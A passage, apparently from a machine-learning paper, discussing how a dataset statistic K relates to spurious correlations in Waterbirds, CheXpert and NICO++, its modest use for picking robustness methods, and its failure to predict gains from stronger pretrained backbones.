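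| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | 30.0 |

CheXpert and Waterbirds have almost the same $K$, but the label and attribute are nearly unrelated in CheXpert. Reweighting also corrects class imbalance, so a high $K$ doesn't have to come from a spurious correlation.

$K$ is somewhat useful for choosing a remedy. Bell and colleagues took the best method from the benchmark with the closest $K$ and applied it to a new dataset. In six of eight cases, this beat the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks.

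$K$ doesn't predict how much a better backbone will help. Waterbirds and NICO++ have very different values of $K$, and methods' scores on the two are negatively correlated, but SWAG pretraining adds about 30 points on both. Waterbirds and CheXpert have nearly equal $K$ but very different gains. The simplest explanation is that the birds and everyday objects in Waterbirds and NICO++ are common in web photographs, while X-rays are not. Bell and colleagues also used only a ResNet-50 to compute $K$ for image datasets. A backbone that relies less on the background would give a different value, so a dataset's closest match could change with the network.
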